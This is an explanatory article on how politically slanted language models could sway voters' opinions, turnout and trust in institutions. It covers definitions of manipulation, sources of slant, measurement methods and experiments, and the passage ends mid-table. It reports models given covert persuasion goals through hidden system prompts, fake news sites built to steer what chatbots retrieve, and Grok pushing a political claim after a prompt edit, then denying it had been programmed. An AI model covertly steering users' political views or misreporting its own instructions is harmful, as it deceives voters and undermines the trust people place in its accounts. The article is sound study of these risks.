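# How a politically biased language model could influence voting and trust in institutions

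## What a politically biased model is, and what it could change in a person

A politically biased language model is a conversational AI system whose answers consistently favour one party, candidate, ideology or view of institutions. This tendency, the model's political slant, can be left or right, or along another line, such as for or against a sitting government. A single lopsided answer does not establish a slant, because these systems generate text partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time.

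Researchers disagree about what an unslanted answer would look like. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) equates neutrality with impartiality between viewpoints, which it says a system can approximate but never reach. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups, and wins it evenly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, look for unequal treatment, such as a model writing a detailed criticism of one religion but hedging when a user requests the same for another. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model that declines every political question treats all sides alike but probably satisfies few people on any of them.

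### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot builds its answer one fragment of a word at a time. At each step, the model computes how probable every possible next fragment is, given the text so far, and the software selects one. Those probabilities depend on training. Developers first adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts a vast body of text well, then refine it to give the kinds of answer they want. This second stage is called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific review, describes it as a growing source of improvements in capability.

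A model's answers also depend on text added to the conversation. The company that provides the model places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, before the user's first message. The software may also add retrieved web pages and notes stored about the user from earlier chats. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for the company's Claude apps supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models. The software writer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that the core prompt is followed by further, unpublished blocks of text on memory, web search and other topics. His evidence was Claude's own description of its context, which is weaker evidence than a published file. If that description is right, people who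 read the public prompt see only part of the text behind an answer, and any part of that text could introduce a political bias.

### Four things that can change

Marta, an invented voter, is a few weeks away from a mayoral election. She supports a rent cap, plans to vote for the sitting mayor, puts her chance of voting at 90%, and trusts the election office to count the votes correctly.

Suppose a conversation with a model about housing convinces a voter that a rent cap would discourage building. This changes her opinion on an issue but not her vote, because she supports the mayor for the new bus lines and has never based her choice on rents.

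Now suppose she learns the challenger would keep her local clinic open, so she switches to the challenger. Her vote choice, meaning the candidate or party a person votes for or says they will vote for, has changed. She always wanted the clinic open, so her opinions on the issues stayed the same.

The model might instead remark, more than once, that the mayor is far ahead and the queues will be long. Marta's preferences stay the same, but she now puts her chance of voting at 50%. This estimate of one's own chance of voting is called voting likelihood. A supporter who stays at home changes the margin between two candidates by one vote, whereas one who switches to the other candidate changes it by two.

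Finally, the model might give Marta a series of answers that dwell on counting errors and seldom mention the checks that caught them. She still votes for the mayor, but she no longer believes that the election office counts accurately. She has lost some of her institutional trust, which is her confidence that bodies such as election offices, courts, government and the press do their work competently and fairly. This loss doesn't change the election result, but it may show on election night if the mayor loses and Marta refuses to believe it.

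A change in one of these outcomes can lead to changes in the others. For example, somebody who distrusts the vote count may see little point in voting. But a study that measured only one of the four outcomes doesn't show whether the other three changed.

### Persuasion, manipulation and nudges

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether fair or unfair. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call its benign form rational persuasion. The persuader's goal is open, the facts are relevant, the evidence is trustworthy, and the listener is persuaded only if the case survives her scrutiny. They also class manipulation as a form of persuasion, one that bypasses a person's capacity to reason.

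The phrase "gets round" is harder to define. In an influential answer quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. A chatbot with an undisclosed political aim fits this definition well. But the definition leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people ordinarily count as manipulation even though the target can hardly miss them. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) adds the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Its appeal to fear was quite open. The definition is also too broad. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and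 manipulation* that many ordinary decisions arise from processes people do not notice, and often nothing is wrong with them.

The rival accounts run into similar trouble. If manipulation is whatever bypasses conscious reasoning, a credible witness would seem to manipulate people who believe them without deliberating. If manipulation is trickery, an attempt to induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion, the definition again excludes nagging. A practical definition therefore counts influence as manipulation if it works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or bypassing their judgement. Klenk dislikes definitions that combine alternative criteria because they can inherit the false positives of each one, and because the criteria call for different remedies. A disclaimer, for example, may deal with a hidden aim but do nothing about a guilt trip. That seems right, and it is a reason to specify which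 criterion an answer meets when calling it manipulative.

By Klenk's own criterion, indifference, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its means were chosen for some reason other than showing the person good reasons. This can cover software without intentions, because its features still have purposes. On this view, a recommender system functions manipulatively if it ranks items to hold attention rather than to show people reasons for choosing a candidate.

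The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" more narrowly, for any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call whoever arranges the setting a choice architect. They want nudges to help people choose better by their own standards, though a nudge need not do so. A chatbot can nudge users through the order in which it lists candidates or through the follow-up questions it suggests.

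Some nudges are manipulative, but philosophers disagree about which ones. One common defence of nudging is that something has to come first in any list, so choosing the order deliberately does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door.

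### True facts, all on one side

Suppose Marta asks a language model for a balanced summary of the mayor's record. The answer lists a one-tenth fall in crime, two new bus lines and a balanced budget. All of this is true, but the answer omits that crime fell just as much in neighbouring cities and that rents rose by a third.

If her view of the mayor improves, she has been persuaded. Whether she has been manipulated depends mostly on things outside the text. If she had asked for the best case for the mayor, the same sentences would be fair advocacy, and she could discount them as she would a campaign leaflet. But she asked for a balanced answer. If somebody selected the facts to win her over while the answer passed for balanced, that aim was hidden from her, and the influence is manipulative even if every sentence is true. It may also count as a nudge, since every candidate is still on her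 ballot and she could get the missing facts by asking one more question. However, this is an easy way to avoid the influence only if she suspects that the answer is slanted.

A model's answer can also be lopsided because its training text was, without anyone intending it. This isn't manipulation under an account that requires an intention to trick, and probably isn't under Klenk's either, which excludes purely accidental influence. Marta is still worse informed than she thinks, and *misleadingness* is a better word for this. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines it without reference to motives, as the extent to which the interpretation that a message encourages diverges from the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its statements are true.

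Biased models may slant their wording more often than they omit facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations six stipulated facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 scenarios from finance to public policy. Each model wrote one summary under a neutral system message and one under a message that stated an institution's goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. Even in the most affected model, the shift amounted to about one fact in every eleven summaries. Wording changed far more. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every mention of a fact leans towards the goal, scores rose by between 0.15 and 0.30. The measure picks up phrases such as "just $8,900", which keeps the number intact but makes the cost sound smaller. Favourable facts also tended to appear earlier. These results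 show that a model can slant a summary while leaving out very little, though they don't measure the effect on readers.

### Accident, ownership and campaigning

A language model's answer can be politically slanted for three reasons. The slant may be unintentional, coming from the training text, the choices made in refining the model, or the pages a search returned. The model's owner may have added it deliberately, through training or the system prompt, so that the model favors one side whenever certain subjects come up. Or someone may have instructed the model to campaign, which gives it a goal for the user, such as getting her to vote for the challenger. It may then raise the subject itself and adapt to her replies.

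Akbulut and colleagues built two versions of the campaigning case, using questions about policy, finance and health rather than candidates. Both system prompts gave the model a covert goal. One directed it to use specific manipulative techniques. The other did not, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The second version comes close to the answer about the mayor, because the model advocates covertly but is instructed to be truthful.

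The same words can come from any of these histories because they all change the probability of the next fragment of text. A thousand one-sided articles in the training data can make "discourages building" a likely continuation after "a rent cap", and so can one line in a system prompt. The cause can't be identified from the finished sentence alone. Klenk makes the general point with "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Phan and colleagues write that leading models' answers to charged political questions are often indistinguishable from those of a model instructed to seem neutral while covertly steering the user. This compares only outputs, so it is not evidence that any company gave such instructions.

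When Marta reads a single answer, the history behind it doesn't change how it affects her. But that history matters a good deal for predicting the next answer, and for deciding whom to blame and what to repair. To discover it, an investigator needs many answers to matched questions, or access to the system prompt and the training records.

### Reading the experiments

People who discuss politics with chatbots probably differed from other people before they started, so comparing users with non-users proves little. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to the slanted model or a control group, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. Asking the same questions before and after makes the estimate of the model's effect more precise, but the control group is still needed because people's answers also change for unrelated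 reasons.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model or turned over information cards, and then rated the belief again. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted information. A difference of zero would not mean that slanted information had no effect. Participants were also asked to commit to a cause in principle and to commit money, because a rating alone doesn't show whether someone would act on a belief.

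Results come in several units. If 40% of the control group and 42% of the treated group choose a candidate, the effect is two percentage points, or a relative rise of 5%, which sounds bigger. On a 0–100 attitude scale, an average shift of four points could mean that everybody moved by four or that one person in ten moved by forty, and in neither case do we know how many votes changed.

Scales also differ between studies, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. With an SD of 25, a shift of four points is 4/25, or 0.16 SD. Most people would barely notice a change that small in themselves, but it could matter across an electorate in a close race.

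Any estimate is also uncertain because chance affects who ends up in which group. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. For a difference between two groups of *n* people each, with the same SD, the interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × SD × √(2/*n*). With an SD of 25 and 1,000 people per group, an estimated effect of four points has an interval from about 1.8 to 6.2. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from about −2.9 to 10.9, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

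Most of the evidence on chatbots and politics comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants have an assigned conversation and answer questions before and after it. These experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it takes place, among people who have a reason to finish it. A field experiment randomises people while they use a system for their own purposes, so its result also depends on whether politics comes up at all. If a slanted conversation moved the people who had it by four points, and one user in twenty had one, the measured effect would be four points in the survey experiment but 0.2 points in the field experiment, which averages over all users.

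## Where a model's political slant comes from and how it is measured

Political slant can enter a chatbot's answers through its training text, its tuning on human preferences, its system prompt, the web pages it retrieves, and the information it has about the user. Only the developer of a commercial model chooses its training text, but anyone who can publish a website has some chance of changing what the model retrieves.

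### Training text

A model picks up the claims and phrasings that are common in its training text, and these can differ by language. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite research in which prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom produced answers more favourable to those countries' regimes. A likely reason is that state-approved articles make up more of the available text in those languages. If so, a government that controls its national press can influence a foreign company's model without any access to it. The developer has more direct control, because it decides which documents the model is trained on.

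It is less clear how much of the slant in American models comes from pretraining. Researchers can investigate this by testing base models, which have learned to predict text but have not gone through post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters, to the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models' answers were near the political centre, except that Llama's fell between those of weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) also found base models near the centre on political quizzes, but his three other methods showed a very mild lean to the left. He notes that base models often answer incoherently, which could obscure any lean.

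### Tuning on human preferences

In post-training, people write example answers or compare several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the examples and the preferred ones. Sometimes another AI model does the comparing. The model can become slanted if the raters prefer answers that sound progressive or conservative, even when nobody asked them to judge politics.

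Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen, Falcon and Llama, and found that all three had moved left. On the 2022 questions, the tuned models clustered around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat's score of −3.06. The average strong Republican scores about +4.2. Qwen had moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The base models had given a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and tuning made their answers more consistent.

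The researchers conclude that tuning introduces the slant or greatly amplifies it. The second claim may be safer, because a model that gives a nearly even mix of answers lands at the centre whether it has no lean or has one that doesn't come through coherently in its answers. The base models mostly kept their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the answers weren't just noise, but tuning may still have brought out associations that were already in the training text. The sample of three model families is also small.

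Developers can use post-training to give a model a political slant deliberately, and so can anyone else able to modify its parameters. Rozado's comparison includes two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which got their opposite slants from further training on politically skewed text. He describes such training as relatively cheap. Post-training can also widen the range of views in an answer. Metaxa and Engler cite work in which training on diverse viewpoints led models to summarise several positions instead of taking one.

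### The system prompt: Grok in May 2025

A change to the system prompt takes effect without retraining. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. One such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a reply that answered a question about a pitcher's salary with a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

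xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change had circumvented its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish its system prompts and to prevent employees from editing them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

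This explanation comes only from xAI, but it fits what happened. The effect of an edited instruction would start and stop abruptly, whereas a slant from training would have been present for longer and would not disappear in an afternoon. Grok's own answers did not help identify the cause. When CNBC asked whether somebody had programmed it to promote the claim, its reply was a denial.

Any employee or manager with permission to edit the prompt could do the same on purpose. People noticed the Grok change because the replies had nothing to do with the questions. An instruction that affected only the wording of political answers, like the institutional goals that Giannouris and colleagues put into their system messages, would be much harder to notice.

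### Retrieved web pages

The web pages a chatbot retrieves can also change the slant of its answers, even when the model stays the same. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, a study of Japan's 2026 Lower House election. Each profile gave a gender and a region, and most added a position on one policy. The models recommended one of eleven parties for each profile.

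Left-wing positions made all five models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Opposition to amending the constitution, for example, raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were equally left-wing on that issue. Four stronger models showed the same pattern after the election.

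Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models could read. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper fully open, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Party sites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's responses. When the researchers asked models to classify web addresses as news media or public relations, they often classified the party newspaper as news.

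The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Both versions of xAI's Grok cited national newspapers far more often than party sites, yet they produced some of the largest shifts towards the Communists. Something besides the open website must have contributed, perhaps the party's prominence in the training text.

Some people in the United States have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, whereas the result in Japan did not require anyone to intend it. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an election reference site that one man built with AI and that Werdmuller considers right-wing. He quotes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but in a second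 round of tests it also began linking to the site often.

Other sites have promoted Democrats. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (NPR, 2026), Huo asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT said at the top of its answer that the Democrat Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan, and it linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting a different Democrat in a competitive race. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR couldn't establish who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Google's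 products avoided promoting the sites, so companies can apparently do something about the problem.

Counting how often chatbots cite a site doesn't measure how much the site slants their answers, since a chatbot might take only a polling date from the Ballot Brief. The answer about McCann is stronger evidence of slant because it favored the site's subject.

Influencing what chatbots retrieve isn't always deceptive, either. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature about whom chatbots had little information. Lloyd published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers later connected his personal history to his policy goals. Anyone who followed the link would have seen that it was a campaign page. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University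 researcher interviewed for the article, considers such influence unacceptable when the source pretends to be a news outlet.

### Personalisation

The notes a chatbot keeps from earlier chats can slant its answers too. Someone who has complained to it about taxes for months may get a different answer about a Senate race from someone who has asked it for help organising a climate march. Researchers have often studied this with invented users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political personas through its memory and custom instructions, and *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models pose as partisan users of ChatGPT and Grok. But these invented users may reveal much more about their politics than typical users do.

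Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent election questions from their accounts. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory.

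To account for chance variation, the researchers subtracted the gap in slant between two answers with the same setting from the average gap between answers with and without memory. The remaining gap was 0.12 SD, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD toward the user's party.

ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. Sources and tone hardly differed between memory on and off, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. Some answers changed much more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off and, with memory on, one rated −3 that recommended the Democrat. For a Republican in Ohio asking about drug costs, memory changed the rating from −1.5 to 0, which shows that an answer can move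 toward the user's party and become more balanced.

These preliminary results come from people willing to install a research tool, and the analysis may change. Using AI judges is less of a problem in this comparison because a judge that rates everything half a point too far left does so for both settings, and the error cancels out. The comparison could miss some personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

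Users can deliberately slant the answers they get by writing custom instructions, and a company could slant answers through what it chooses to store. The Princeton result doesn't require anyone to intend a slant, since a system that tries to be relevant to each user may favour the arguments that user already likes. In Fortune (2025), Cen, a researcher who worked on an MIT study of election answers, suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop from there.

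### How researchers score slant

The simplest way to measure a model's slant is to give it a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, places people on an economic and a social axis based on how far they agree with a series of statements. Rozado gave this quiz and two others to conversational models ten times each, and on average the models scored left of centre on both axes.

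He also criticises the method. People rarely make a chatbot choose from a fixed list of answers, so its choices may not resemble what it writes in ordinary use. Whoever writes a quiz's statements and scoring rules also decides where the political centre is.

Aldahoul and colleagues deal with the calibration problem by giving models questions that real people have answered. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, to rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and to answer the election survey as voters. They then placed models and people on the same scale. For the court, they used a statistical model in which the probability of choosing one side of a case is Φ(*βθ* − *α*). Here *θ* is the position of the justice or the AI model, *β* is how sharply the case divides left from right, *α* adjusts for how readily everyone chooses that side, and Φ converts the result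 into a probability. Cases that split the court along left-right lines therefore provide much more information about each position than unanimous cases, which have a *β* near zero.

The three comparisons produced different results. Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main partisan dimension but liberal on civil rights. Compared with the justices, all of them were to the left of moderate conservatives such as John Roberts. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and several were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

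Even the ranking of the models changed with the role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when acting as a legislator and among the most liberal when acting as a voter, and the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. A description of a model's political position therefore means little unless it specifies the role and the questions.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers, but less. When the researchers rephrased the instruction to answer as a voter, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of them changed, though the researchers call the positions essentially invariant. Several models refused to take positions when asked to answer as a language model.

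Ratings of free text come closer to ordinary use. Rozado counted phrases typical of each party's members of Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans, in thousands of policy recommendations written by models. In a check on a million news articles, the phrase counts correlated strongly with independent ratings of the outlets' bias (r = 0.80). He acknowledges that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make a model seem to lean left when it was only using ordinary words. He also had an AI model label the viewpoint of each recommendation, so any slant in that model would affect the labels.

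In 2026, The Washington Post asked chatbots more than two dozen political questions, with a limit of 30 words per answer, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The limit favours models that fit both sides into a short answer over those that would have presented the second side later in a longer one.

With paired prompts, researchers send two requests that differ only in their political target and compare the replies. Aldahoul and colleagues mention a study in which researchers asked for limericks about politicians from different parties and compared how flattering they were. Phan and colleagues similarly compare criticisms of two religions. This method doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre, but the two targets must be comparable. If only one of two politicians has a fraud conviction, a less flattering limerick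 about that politician isn't necessarily evidence of bias.

Results also depend on how researchers access the model. Most audits use the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send questions directly. The Algorithms+Elections Project, citing Kirgis and colleagues (2026), reports that consumer chatbots differ substantially from models accessed this way because the chatbots add the company's instructions, search tools and personalisation. An API test can therefore miss three of the five places where slant enters.

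Results can also depend on when a model is tested. Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, AI Watchman, sends the same questions every week. It recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion while the Texas legislature was debating abortion medication in 2025, and a return to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know the cause, but a test from that week alone would have been misleading about how GPT-5 usually responds.

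### Which way current models lean

Most studies of language models and American politics find that the models lean left, though by varying amounts. Aldahoul and colleagues found that about half of the positions they measured on the voter survey were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

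The researchers argue that models can look moderate overall because strong liberal and conservative positions cancel out. This describes some models well, such as Mistral Large, which was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. It describes the group less well, at least on the voter survey, where few positions were strongly conservative. The models' answers also fell on one side more consistently than the median voter's. The researchers scored each liberal answer −1 and each conservative answer +1, then calculated the variance. It averaged 0.60 for the models, about the same as for strong partisans, and was 0.79 for the median voter. These variances correspond to about 82% and 73% of answers on one side.

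Political slant varies by company, and xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average in this study. Hindi (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test, while Google's Gemini offered both sides. About 10,000 US respondents rated models' answers and perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to a summary that Shimabukuro (2026) produced with ChatGPT's help.

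Some alarming figures combine political slant with other problems. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a materially flawed answer about the midterms at 90%, but that figure covers factual errors and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets as well as partisan lean.

Outside the United States, the pattern is less regular. When Miyazaki and Hall's profiles gave no policy position, three of the five models most often recommended the Liberal Democratic Party, Japan's dominant conservative party, and the other two usually declined to choose. In Denmark, chatbots favoured certain parties rather than one side of politics. They recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Some models never suggested the Conservatives or Venstre,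 another centre-right party, as a first choice. In China, the relevant divide is between the government and its critics. Metaxa and Engler report that models such as DeepSeek refuse about a third of questions on topics that are sensitive there.

### What counts as neutral

All these findings describe a model's political position relative to that of some person or group. Calling the difference a bias requires saying what the model's position should be. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word for this reason. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth, and they see no agreed political truth to compare a model with.

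Political neutrality could be defined as the midpoint between the parties or as average public opinion, and the two can be far apart. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, Aldahoul and colleagues place the median voter near 0.30. A model that answered at 0.50 would be halfway between the two groups but well to the right of the median voter. If its developer retrained it to match the median voter, Republicans could fairly complain that it was now closer to the Democrats. The midpoint also moves whenever one party becomes more extreme, and it is hard to define in an election with eleven parties. A drawback of using average opinion is that a majority can be wrong about a fact.

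That problem leads some people to prefer expert consensus or, more broadly, accuracy. Metaxa and Engler point to research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. They argue that misinformation is more common in right-aligned discourse, and that forcing such a model back to the centre could make it less truthful. A conservative critic might reply that experts' own political leanings affect which questions they study and what they count as settled.

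Rozado wants models to stick to accurate facts and stay neutral on lawful value judgements. This works well for some questions. For example, economists can study whether a rent cap reduces building, but their findings can't settle how much new housing a city should give up to protect existing tenants. In practice, facts and value judgements are often mixed together, and an accurate answer can still be one-sided, like the summary of the mayor's record.

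Paired prompts test for equal treatment, which requires only that a model apply the same rules to everyone. Developers' stated aims differ: Metaxa and Engler quote Anthropic on "political even-handedness", whereas OpenAI emphasises objectivity. Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy when the evidence favours one side, since two claims may deserve different amounts of doubt. It also depends on who counts as a side. The models that directed left-wing Japanese voters to the Communists treated left and right much alike, because they directed voters with right-wing positions to the Liberal Democrats just as reliably. Reiwa and the Social Democrats had reason to complain, but a test that compared only left with right would have missed the problem.

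## Nudging opinions through slanted answers and suggested wording

A chatbot can influence a person's opinion without openly arguing for anything. When someone asks what a bill would do, the chatbot has to choose which few facts to include, which to put first and what to call the bill. A political slant can affect all of these choices, as well as which side's objections the chatbot answers and what it offers to do next.

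### One bill, two true answers

Suppose Marta's city is considering a bill that would allow buildings of up to four flats on plots now limited to single houses. Supporters call it the Homes for All Bill, and opponents call it the density bill. A neighbouring city passed the same law five years ago. Since then it has gained 1,200 homes, rents have risen by 8%, compared with 14% in similar cities, and traffic on main roads has grown by 6%. In Marta's city, landlords would have to offer one in ten new flats below the market rent, buildings of this size would no longer need a public hearing, and the city would have to spend $9 million on water pipes.

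Marta asks a chatbot what the bill would do. One answer might read:

> The Homes for All Bill would legalise small apartment buildings on plots that now allow only single houses. A neighbouring city that passed the same law has gained 1,200 homes, and its rents rose by 8%, compared with 14% in similar cities. Landlords would have to offer one new flat in ten below the market rent. Some residents worry about traffic, but traffic in the neighbouring city grew by only 6% in five years. Would you like to know how to support the bill?

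A different answer could use the same set of facts:

> The density bill would end single-house zoning and let developers put up apartment blocks without a public hearing. In a neighbouring city that passed the same law, traffic grew by 6% and rents still rose by 8%. The city would also have to spend $9 million on water pipes. Supporters point to 1,200 new homes next door, but landlords here could charge full market rent for nine in ten of the new flats. Would you like to know how to object?

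| | Answer that favours the bill | Answer that opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts chosen | New homes, slower growth in rents, cheaper flats | Lost hearing, traffic, higher rents, cost of pipes |
| Facts left out | Lost hearing, cost of pipes | Rents in similar cities |
| Order | New homes near the start, traffic near the end | Lost hearing at the start, new homes near the end |
| Labels | "Homes for All", "small apartment buildings" | "density bill", "developers", "apartment blocks" |
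| Objection that gets a reply | Opponents' worry about traffic | Supporters' point about new homes |
| Default next step | How to support the bill | How to object |

Both answers include the 8% rise in rents, but only one also gives the figure for similar cities, and that comparison suggests that the law kept rents down. Without it, the law seems to have failed. Marta could check every sentence in either answer without finding an error, so fact-checking alone wouldn't reveal the slant.

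Real answers show some of the same differences. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 topics. The models declined 36% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies and 17% of the equivalent requests about Trump's. Their answers about positive effects averaged 170 words for Biden's policies and 147 for Trump's, while their answers about negative effects averaged 144 words for Biden's and 165 for Trump's. A user who asked all four questions would read more praise of Biden and more criticism of Trump, even if every answer was accurate.

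Answers can also differ in the considerations they raise. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the same model. When the researchers had GPT-4 label the conversations, they found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, but the framing did differ. The conservative version appealed to security and safety more often than the neutral version, while the liberal version differed from the neutral version most in its use of fairness and economic arguments. Similarly, Giannouris and colleagues found that institutional goals changed a summary's wording much more than its selection of facts.

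One of Fisher and colleagues' transcripts is close to Marta's case. A Republican asked the conservative version of the model what multifamily zoning was, and soon leaned towards supporting it because it would give renters more options. The model agreed that it could, but added that opponents feared overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. When the participant suggested that expensive buildings might cause fewer problems, the model again agreed and added more objections. It never answered any of the objections. The participant had agreed with expanding such zoning before the conversation and strongly disagreed afterwards. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but the researchers also measured the effect across the whole group.

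### Undisclosed partisan instructions

Fisher and colleagues recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans in the United States and told them only that they would be using AI language models. They randomly assigned each person to one of the three versions, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The software gave the model its political slant by adding hidden text to each message.

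In the opinion task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies, discussed each with the model, and rated it again. One policy was a type conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage) or a foreign policy of acting without regard to other countries. The other was a type liberals tend to support, either multifamily zoning or the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trafficking in illegally obtained wildlife and plants. Most participants used the model like a search engine, with about 81% first asking what the policy was and only about 6% asking for the model's opinion.

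The researchers used ordinal logistic regression, a method for ordered outcomes without a fixed distance between steps, to compare changes in opinion. Each coefficient below compares a slanted model with the neutral one. Positive coefficients mean a more conservative change, and negative ones a more liberal change. Raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio. For example, a coefficient of 0.98 means the odds of a more conservative change were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral model.

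| Policy | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
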